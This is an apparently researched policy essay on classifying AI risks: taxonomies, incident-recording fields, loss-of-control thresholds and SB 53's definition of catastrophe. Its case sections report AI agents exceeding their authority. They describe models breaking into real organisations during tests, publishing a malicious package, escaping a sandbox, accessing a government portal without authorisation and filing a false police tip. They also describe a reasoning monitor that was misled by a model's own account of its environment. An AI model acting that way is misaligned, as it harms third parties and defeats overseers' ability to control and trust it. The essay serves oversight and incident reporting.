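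The repository's record on stability is mixed. It added a subdomain for multi-agent risks without disturbing the rest, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. But its numbering is inconsistent. In the 2025 version of the paper, code 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, while the website reverses the two. Anyone who joined two datasets by code alone could therefore count romance scams as weapons development. The UN's table of old and new hazard codes is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

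Only some of the classes have a data source, and for others one is hardly possible. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, applies the MIT domains to its records. One snapshot shows 283 incidents under malicious actors, 261 under system safety and failures, 219 under discrimination and 109 under misinformation. A program assigned the incidents to these domains, and the database labels its description of the taxonomy provisional. No incident database could cover competitive dynamics this way, because a race between companies is not an incident.

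Rao and colleagues found that the subjects researchers emphasise, such as governance, effects on society and loss of human agency, account for fewer than 15% of recorded incidents. This is weak evidence that researchers worry about the wrong things, because the database relies on media reports, and slow changes in who makes decisions seldom produce a news story tied to a date. Developers' documents don't yet help much either. Rao and colleagues examined model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 64,116 with a section on risks, 52,983 still had the unfilled template.

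### Shorter lists for catastrophic risk

Most people who work on catastrophic risk use much shorter lists. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, sets out the four categories of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation:

- malicious use;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them;
- organisational risks, where human factors and complex systems make accidents likelier;
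- rogue AIs, which people struggle to control.

All four are causes, so the list roughly follows one principle, but they can all operate in the same event. Suppose a company hurries a release to beat a rival, its managers skip a safety review, and the agent then escapes from its test environment. That event involves a race, an organisational failure and a rogue AI. The categories overlap because two of them are drivers. Grey and Segerie avoid much of this overlap by listing competitive pressure, corporate indifference and failures of coordination separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk worse. They also list accidents as amplifiers, which is less convincing because an accident is an event rather than a driver.

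Slattery and colleagues found that the Center for AI Safety's categories cover only six of the 24 MIT subdomains. This narrow coverage is mostly reasonable for a list of catastrophic risks, since a problem like biased hiring software is unlikely to cause a global disaster. None of the headings depends on a particular technology, so they should last. The list also has a separate heading for organisational failures, which people who think mainly about what models can do easily forget. Its main weakness is that the categories need different kinds of data. Someone could count malicious attacks, but would need quite different indicators to track an AI race.

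The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that experts write for governments, sorts risks into three groups, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its coverage is wider, at 11 MIT subdomains in the 2025 edition, and the groups are broad enough to fit many new technologies. But the sorting principle is inconsistent, because malicious use and malfunctions differ in intent, while systemic risks are distinguished by arising across a whole society. The 2025 edition also put loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable answers, although an AI system that outmanoeuvres its operators is highly competent, and Chin classes it that way. A combined count of malfunctions would be nearly useless, because a few escaped agents would barely change a total that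 included thousands of wrong answers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The principle used to sort them is hard to identify. CBRN and cyber offence are fields of attack, manipulation is a technique, and loss of control is a failure of oversight. An agent that escapes its developer's control, tricks an employee into giving up a password and enters a power company's network belongs under loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence.

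That matters less for a regulator than for a statistician. A regulator can ask a developer whether it has assessed all four risks, and overlap does no harm if it has. Developers can also collect data by testing models for many of the relevant abilities before release. A fixed list of four would miss new kinds of danger, but Chin reports that the Code also describes features to use in selecting risks, including speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off further harm. These features are likely to stay useful longer than a list of named threats.

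AI companies sort risks mainly by capability, and Chin finds that their safety frameworks generally assess what a model can do. Chin also finds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour among the areas of consensus. The capabilities covered vary by company and framework version. In 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI research and development. Google DeepMind covered CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and also addressed misalignment.

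These lists do best on data, because each company can test its own models while it can still delay their release. They also come closest to sorting by a single principle. But they leave out harm from models that are not capable enough, such as a medical program that misses tumours, and harm from many ordinary systems interacting. They are not very stable either, since companies revise the categories as models improve. The headings also differ between companies. "AI self-improvement" at one company and "AI research and development" at another overlap heavily, but they do not necessarily use the same test. Counting the models that had reached the threshold at each company could therefore compare different things.

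### Recording several answers separately

The alternative is to record several attributes of each risk in separate fields, rather than look for a single best heading. A used-car website does this with make, year and fuel, so nobody has to decide whether a 2019 electric Renault belongs with the Renaults or with the electric cars. These fields are called facets, and a classification built from them is faceted. The MIT causal taxonomy already works this way.

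Chin applies the idea to catastrophic AI risks. The paper, from August 2025, describes six of them: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin chose the first three because leading AI companies commonly test for them, and the others because they have different features and people increasingly regard them as credible. Each risk has a value on seven dimensions:

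- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI system succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both bring the harm about.
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or from the interaction of several.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a direct chain, or involves feedback loops and cascades.
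- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

Classifying risks this way lets analysts attach remedies to the values of the seven fields instead of to named risks. Chin suggests checks on customers for intentional harms and analysis of past failures for unintentional ones. For harms that come from several agents, Chin's suggestions include mapping how the agents interact. When a new risk appears, an analyst can fill in the fields and have a first list of measures the same day.

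The values Chin assigns are less convincing than the method. CBRN and cyber offence have identical entries except under entity, so the seven fields hardly distinguish them. A field for the type of harm or the sector would have separated them, but Chin includes neither. Chin also gives CBRN an internalised reach, meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, but most victims of a released pathogen would be bystanders. The text gives gradual loss of control "variable" competency and order, while the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order".

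Some of this is to be expected when one author makes the judgements, and Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. But 9 of the 42 entries in the summary table are "variable", possibly because the paper rates whole classes of risk. Cyber offence as a class can involve either humans or AI systems, but an investigator can often find out which was involved in a particular attack. So facets probably work better on events than on broad risks.

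### One pathway from hazard to harm

Chin also maps how each risk could lead to harm. For cyber offence, the steps run from a capable model, through a malicious user, to attacks on various targets and then to serious damage. The hospital case fits this pathway:

1. A developer releases a model that can find and exploit flaws in software.
2. A criminal gets access to it and orders an attack on a hospital.
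3. The agent enters the network through an unpatched server.
4. The appointment system fails, and the hospital postpones operations.
5. Some patients become more ill while they wait.

Each of the five sorting principles corresponds to one of these steps. The release of the model is the step used to sort by capability, and the criminal's order is the one used to sort by cause. The break-in is the hazardous event, the failed appointment system places the case in the health sector, and the sicker patients are the harm. Much of the disagreement between AI taxonomies is therefore about which step in the same chain of events to use as the label.

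Sources also use terms such as "hazard" for different steps in the causal chain. Chin calls the capable model the hazard and the attack the event, partly because the same capability can serve defence. In the disaster agencies' terms, the attack is the hazard and the capability is a driver that makes attacks more likely. If a year brought five models capable of serious attacks and 5,000 attacks, there would be five hazards in Chin's terms and 5,000 in the agencies' terms.

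The pathway also shows where a remedy would act. Chin places some measures early, such as reducing what models can do, some in the middle, such as stronger cyber defences, and some late, to limit the damage. In the hospital example, patching the server would break the chain at step 3, and a paper appointment book would make step 4 less severe. If a faulty agent had entered the network by itself, with no criminal involved, step 2 would be different but both measures would still help.

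Chin cites as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Modern AI was probably not involved, but the later part of the pathway, from intrusion to physical damage, has already happened. This makes the pathway better grounded than the one for sudden loss of control, which Chin bases on a work of fiction.

Some risks have no event in the middle of the chain. Chin notes that no single event sets off the environmental harm from data centres, because emissions add up continuously. Intrusions can be monitored by counting them, but a standing condition like this has to be monitored by measuring its level, such as tonnes of carbon a year.

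### Why some failures become global

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) addresses how a local failure turns into a worldwide one, which neither Chin's dimensions nor the companies' lists explain. It covers asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and describes each scenario by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In its asteroid example, the critical system is the food system, the mechanism is dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sun, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

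This groups risks with unrelated causes. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky and ruin harvests, but sorting by cause would assign them separately to astronomers, geologists and diplomats. Avin and colleagues point out that growing food without sunlight could help in all three cases. They don't claim that it automatically deserves priority, since cost, effectiveness and probability also matter.

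For the hospital, the critical system would be health care, and the failures to prevent harm would include the unpatched server and the missing paper backup. The spread mechanism is the most useful addition, because it would show whether other hospitals run the same faulty software. Avin and colleagues note that a cyberattack can cascade through critical systems at the speed of digital communication, and that a self-copying program could make the cascade even faster. An AI classification should record the spread mechanism, because without it an isolated outage in a small town looks the same as the first outage in a national wave.

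Avin and colleagues accept that the critical systems in their own scheme overlap, as ocean acidity does with the carbon cycle. Their main table covers only critical systems and spread mechanisms, because adding failures of prevention would divide each scenario into many finer ones. As a result, a pandemic from a laboratory leak and one that starts on a poorly monitored farm occupy the same cells, although they call for different policies. AI appears as only one of eight scenarios, "weaponised artificial intelligence", which is too broad to tell AI risks apart.

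The best arrangement for monitoring AI is probably a main list of hazardous events, with exactly one place for each event and a few facets attached. Cause, capability, type of harm, sector and spread mechanism would be enough facets to start with. Totals would come only from the main list, so an intrusion ordered by a criminal would count once even if it harmed both patients and a bank. Standing conditions would have a separate branch that records levels instead of counts.

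Existing projects show that people can keep records like this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies incidents by domain, cause, type and severity of harm, affected people and alleged developer, among other fields. Its researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have also mapped over 1,000 governance documents by risk, actor, sector and stage of development (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

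The main drawback of using many dimensions is the extra work. Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations even if the option "variable" is excluded, and most would stay empty. Each extra field also gives coders another chance to disagree. The OECD left most of the fields in its reporting form optional, and an AI scheme should be at least as sparing with required fields.

### When a short, overlapping list is enough

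Companies still have reason to keep their short lists. People can remember three or four headings in a meeting, but probably not 24 subdomains, let alone 192 combinations. The headings also match how companies divide up the work. Biologists can test whether a model helps with pathogens, and security engineers can test whether it breaks into networks. A manager couldn't use a set of facet values to find out who is responsible for cyber risk.

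Overlap between categories can make testing more reliable. If an agent might talk an employee into revealing a password, both the manipulation team and the cyber team have a reason to test for it, and one may notice what the other missed. Grey and Segerie accept overlap because they use their categories to explain AI risk and expect most real cases to combine several causes.

A short list works for dividing up work or explaining risks, as long as nobody adds up the entries. If the manipulation team reports two cases and the cyber team reports three, the company may have had five events or only three, because both teams may have counted the same ones. A short list can also leave some dangers without a team to cover them. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 5% of the documents they reviewed, and a company with biology, cyber and autonomy teams could easily have nobody who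 tests what happens when thousands of its agents interact with a competitor's.

Companies can keep the short list and avoid most of these problems if they treat its headings as labels on a common set of records. The password case would have one record with two labels, "cyber" and "manipulation". Each team would find it under its own label, and the annual total would include it once. Someone would also have to review the unlabelled records regularly, because a danger assigned to no team would appear there first.

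## Classifying events that combine misuse and autonomous action

Cause is the facet that people most often want to turn back into a heading. Many lists of catastrophic AI risks separate harm that people do with AI from harm that AI systems do by themselves. Hendrycks separates malicious use from rogue AIs, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, lists expert help with weapons, serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of control as separate kinds of conduct. Companies divide their work in a similar way. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic examined catastrophes that its models might contribute to largely through their own actions, and left out those in which intentional harm by people is central.

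Agents fit this division badly, because a person can choose the goal while the agent chooses the steps. A criminal may tell an agent to get money out of a company and leave everything else to it. A person chose that harm, but an AI system decided whom to deceive and which server to break into. Or an analyst may ask an agent for hospital waiting times, and the agent may break into a database to get them. Nobody meant any harm, so this isn't misuse, but the agent was only trying to do what the analyst wanted, so "rogue" hardly fits either. (Noetel and colleagues acknowledge that two of the risk classes in their expert survey overlap.)

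### How the UN merged its tsunamis and earthquakes

In 2025, UNDRR and ISC merged the UN's four tsunami entries, which had differed by trigger, such as an earthquake, a volcanic eruption or an underwater landslide. They merged them because, for people who use the list, a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever triggers it. A town with twenty minutes to clear its beach needs the same sirens and road uphill in each case. UNDRR and ISC also moved the entry from the geological hazards, where its usual causes belong, to the meteorological and hydrological hazards.

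The merger of the earthquake entries is closer to the AI problem. The old list had separate entries for ground shaking from ordinary earthquakes, from volcanic ones, and from those that people induce, for example by filling reservoirs or setting off underground explosions. The new list has one entry for all of them, although some are natural and others are caused by companies that could be liable for the damage. Liquefaction and subsidence went through similar mergers. Each profile still covers triggers in its sections on drivers and links to other hazards.

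The mergers support also classifying AI incidents by event and recording the cause separately. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer network, the event counts as a network intrusion whether a criminal ordered it, a tester triggered it by mistake, or the agent did it while doing another task.

UNDRR and ISC don't apply the rule everywhere. Some of their eight types, such as technological and biological hazards, still describe an origin, and they group seismic and volcanic hazards by the processes deep in the earth that produce them. Their reason for merging the tsunamis applies to intrusions only if the intrusions are alike, and they may not be. A thief who uses an agent has reason to make it delete the logs and sell the data, whereas Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide the evidence when they attacked outside companies during tests.

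Before merging two AI entries, the list's maintainers should check whether responders would do the same things in the first hours of both events. For intrusions, the response would be mostly the same, since responders would disconnect the machine, change the passwords, and find out what the intruder copied. If a ransom demand followed, it would be a separate event with its own entry, linked to the intrusion.

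### Four cases

Four fields cover most of what people want to know about an event's cause: who set the goal, how much a person directed the work, whether the system departed from its instructions, and which safeguards were active. Some recent cases are a fair test of these fields because people and AI systems divided the decisions differently in each.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to spy on organisations around the world. The operators chose about thirty targets and told Claude the work was defensive security testing. Claude then did most of the hacking, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

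In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government learned of it only in September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

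Several agents also attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three incidents where Claude had broken into real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests, the connection was open. The models behaved differently:

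- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
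- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In another test case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs there and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

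The last case is much smaller. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories, one of which is sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The company judges that all four had minimal real-world impact.

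| Case | Who set the goal | How much a person directed | Departure from instructions | Setting and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Hostile operators | Chose the targets and stepped in at a few points | Obeyed its users, against the developer's rules | Public product; the operators got around its safeguards |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, with a health research task | Set the task and left the steps to the agent | Access without authorisation | Internal training and evaluation |
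| Attacks during Anthropic's tests | Testers, with a simulated break-in | Not at all during the runs | Broke no stated limit on targets, but attacked real organisations | Product safeguards off; internet open by mistake |
| False police tip | Anthropic in outline, the model in detail | Did not choose the particular task | Submitted a form it should have left alone | Work on live websites |

### Where the fields need more detail

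Only the espionage campaign would fit easily into a list with one class for misuse and one for rogue AI. The other three events are not misuse in the usual sense, because nobody meant to harm the victims, but they are not clearly rogue AI either. On its research blog, Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its test incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes OpenAI's models similarly. The two classes therefore overlap but also leave out some real events, possibly many.

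The fields do better, but they can't be simple yes-or-no boxes. "Who set the goal" has to allow for a capture-the-flag exercise in which the testers ordered an attack but meant it to hit only a simulation. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic gave a broad assignment and the model made up the specific task, so recording only "human" or only "AI" would be incomplete.

Whether a system departed from instructions depends on whose instructions they were. Claude did what the spies wanted but broke its developer's rules, so the "departure from instructions" field should have one part for the user and one for the developer. Each part needs at least three values: the system followed its instructions, broke an explicit one, or exceeded its authority where the instructions did not cover the action. The attacks during Anthropic's tests belong under the third value because the prompts did not state which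 systems were in scope. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if they had.

The amount of human direction can change during an event. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available AI models can power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Someone who released such a worm would have chosen the first victim but perhaps none of the others. It therefore makes sense to record how much a person directed the event at the start, and again when the harm occurred.

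Matias and Zhang also argue that risk criteria should account for autonomy, deployment context and tool use, which is a reason to record what an agent could reach as well as which filters were on. The type of monitoring is worth recording too, because results can differ by type. When Anthropic tried its newer safeguards on the test incidents, live monitors that can block an action caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted that description.

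### When investigators change their minds

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic attributed its three incidents more to faults in operations and the harness (the software around a model in a test) than to misaligned models. By September 9, it had concluded that the models' behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

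The new view came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its run and edited what it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to rely, as it did in July, on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

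Anyone who had sorted the incidents by cause would have had to move all three from accidents to misaligned AI within six weeks. This would have changed the totals for both classes, even though the number of break-ins stayed the same. Entries that nobody updated would still list the old cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the events to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, an explanation close to the company's own at the time.

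That attribution is incomplete but not wrong. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection and the models' recklessness both contributed, so a cause field must allow more than one cause. It should also record who made each judgement and when. Almost all the evidence in these cases comes from the companies that built the models, and a company may prefer to blame a faulty connection. Anthropic's revision went against that interest, which makes it more believable. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

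### Degrees of loss of control

None of these fields records whether anyone could have stopped the system. The danger that no one can is usually called loss of control, but definitions vary widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two that came out of broad consultation. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A coding agent once deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the Code's definition but not under the Report's, because people easily regained control.

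Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead of a single line:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. They put the deleted database here, and do not count it as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

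These degrees are based on a review of how 130 works describe loss of control. Those works contain 40 scenarios that show in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Half of these figures came from matching the scenario to an existing estimate and half from rough calculation. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

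The team then plotted the scenarios by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use economic damage as a stand-in:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $550 trillion scores 100 and marks the region of existential catastrophe. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Eight scenarios fell between the two boundaries, and the four extinction scenarios were at the top.

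The degrees are useful in conversation because they give people different words for a deleted database and the end of humanity, but the measurements behind them are weaker. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has identical scores on the two scales, and the graph effectively has one dimension. The scenarios also don't determine where the lower line should be. The least expensive one cost $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would fit the data just as well.

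Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of less costly scenarios that the term does not cover smaller events. But people who write about the future dangers of AI tend to pick dramatic examples, which may be the only reason small ones are absent. The choice of threshold also affects how an event is classified. The same US assessment set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so an agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could be a national-level event in the government's terms but only a Deviation in the Playbook's.

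It would be better to leave the amount of damage to the severity field and record control directly, by noting how long the system ran before it stopped, who or what stopped it, and how much effort that took. In the case of the internal research model, the damage appears to have been small, so classifying by damage would make it a Deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. But the model stopped by itself without anyone containing it, and when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most of those runs.

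Separate fields would also make it possible to record a system that had quietly copied itself to many servers but had not yet done any harm. A dollar scale would place it close to zero, even though it might be very hard to remove. Stix and colleagues describe this kind of danger when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may find it hard to tell when they lost it.

### The case for sorting by cause first

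One good reason to classify events mainly by cause is that different causes need different safeguards. The customer checks that hinder spies would not have kept Claude out of the companies it attacked during tests. Those incidents called for isolated test networks, clearer prompts and changes in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such measure, a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

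Liability also differs. To convict a spy, a prosecutor has to prove what the spy intended. If an AI agent goes wrong during a harmless task, there may be no human intent to prove, and the case is more likely to depend on what the developer knew and which precautions it skipped.

Forecasting may be the best reason to count criminal and accidental attacks separately. The number of criminal attacks depends on how many criminals can get a capable model and what they stand to gain, and criminals will change their methods when defences improve. The number of accidental attacks depends on how many agents are at work, what they can reach and how often a particular model misbehaves. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Those rates could help to predict accidents, but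 not how many spies will try to use the models. A combined total could also hide a change. It would stay at 100 if 60 criminal intrusions and 40 accidental ones in one year became 80 and 20 in the next.

Tsunami warnings show that the trigger matters even after risk profiles are merged. Seismometers can give early notice of a tsunami caused by an earthquake, but may miss one caused by the collapse of a volcano's flank. The warning centre therefore needs to know about triggers, which the merged profile still lists.

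Separate fields work well for forecasting. An analyst can plot the events in which a person intended harm, and plot the rest separately, from a single file that lists each event once. The fields also help with prevention, perhaps more than a division by cause would, because an event of one kind may call for a remedy designed for the other. Anthropic normally uses its cyber filters to prevent misuse, but it found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the test incidents it first disclosed. Someone who filed those incidents under misaligned AI, and considered only remedies for misalignment, might have missed the filters, which were the simplest remedy. Conversely, if the espionage campaign were filed under misuse, it would go to the people who investigate accounts, but researchers who work on model behaviour also need to know how the spies persuaded Claude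 to help. OpenAI seems to see the need for a joint approach, since it wants to work with Australia on how to identify, disclose and respond to AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional".

The fields are less useful for settling liability, because they record facts that a court could use but don't establish who must pay. Some laws also attach duties to particular causes. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report certain incidents, including loss of control. A regulator would need a rule that translates the fields into its legal classes. For example, the rule could class an event as loss of control if no person could stop the system and someone was hurt. If the law changed, the regulator could rewrite the rule and apply it to the old records.

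Missing information will be a problem whether events are classified first by type or by cause. Slattery's team often could not assign a clear intent to the risks in the MIT repository, and investigators of real attacks may do no better at first. Suppose the intent were unknown for a third of events. If events were classified first by type, the separate counts of criminal and accidental intrusions would be unreliable, but the total number of intrusions would still be sound. If they were classified first by cause, a third of them would be classed as "unknown" or assigned a cause by guesswork.

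Classification should start with cause only when teams are assessing dangers that have not yet produced any events. Testing whether a model might sabotage its own developer takes different experiments from testing whether criminals can get around a filter, so Anthropic had good reason to limit its 2025 risk report to one of the two. Even in these assessments, cause can be hard to identify. Stix and colleagues grouped their scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often with one triggering another, and the team found it largely impossible to separate them consistently. Assessment teams can keep their division by cause, but they should describe it with the same field values as the incident records, so that anyone studying sabotage by an AI system can find every past event in which a system exceeded its authority.

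## Setting the threshold for "catastrophic"

Two intrusions can match in every recorded detail, including the method of entry and the degree of human direction, even if one closed a clinic for an afternoon and the other killed hundreds of people. A classification therefore has to record the harm and set a threshold for calling it "catastrophic". Several American laws set that threshold at 51 people killed or seriously injured, while some researchers set it at millions of deaths.

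### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and other American lawmakers have since borrowed its definition. The law covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the definition. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the danger must be that a frontier model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

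- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The committee's synopsis mentions only deaths, but the law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed ten people and badly injured 45 would qualify. The total must exceed 50, so an attack that killed exactly 50 people and injured nobody would not qualify.

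The clause on cyberattacks applies only when nobody meaningfully oversees the model. An attack that killed 60 hospital patients would probably meet the definition if a criminal gave an agent one order and left it to run, but might not if the criminal watched throughout and approved each step. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the operators stepped in at a few decision points, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was meaningful oversight. This is another reason to record human direction in its own field rather than build it into the definition of a catastrophe.

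### How 100 people became 50

SB 53 followed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties, without giving a number, and to at least $500 million in damage. In July 2025, SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and it covered any model able to conduct or assist in a cyberattack, with or without human oversight.

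By September 5, legislators had lowered the threshold from 100 to 50, cut "scheme, or course of conduct", and added the condition about oversight. The committee's September analysis lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including a higher revenue cut-off for large developers and a lower maximum fine. The list omits the drop to 50, which would not have addressed those concerns because a lower threshold makes the law cover more. Perhaps supporters accepted the narrower wording in return for the lower number, but that is a guess.

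New York's reason for its threshold is clearer. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) shows that the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk are now identical. Consistency is a good reason for two states to use the same number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 50.

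Even specialists can mix up the direction of such a change. In an earlier version of the comparison, Gluck described California's threshold as higher than New York's, at 50 deaths against 100. California's was lower, since an event needs fewer victims to reach it. Writing "51 or more people" or "100 or more people" avoids the ambiguity of calling a threshold high, strict or tough.

### The same numbers in federal bills

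California's figures then spread to other legislation. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that the definitions in the Illinois bill and the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, largely matched those of California and New York. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* gives the federal draft's threshold for deaths and serious injuries as more than 50 people.

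The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets the threshold at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It differs from California's law in the kinds of conduct it covers. It counts help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with biological and other weapons, which closes part of the gap for attacks that a person directs. The help need not be expert-level, but it must not be publicly available.

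Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that defines catastrophic risk in terms of "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53. The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. In October, news outlets reported that the company had shown members of Congress a draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly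 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account. Anthropic confirmed the draft and described it as the proposals in its June framework.

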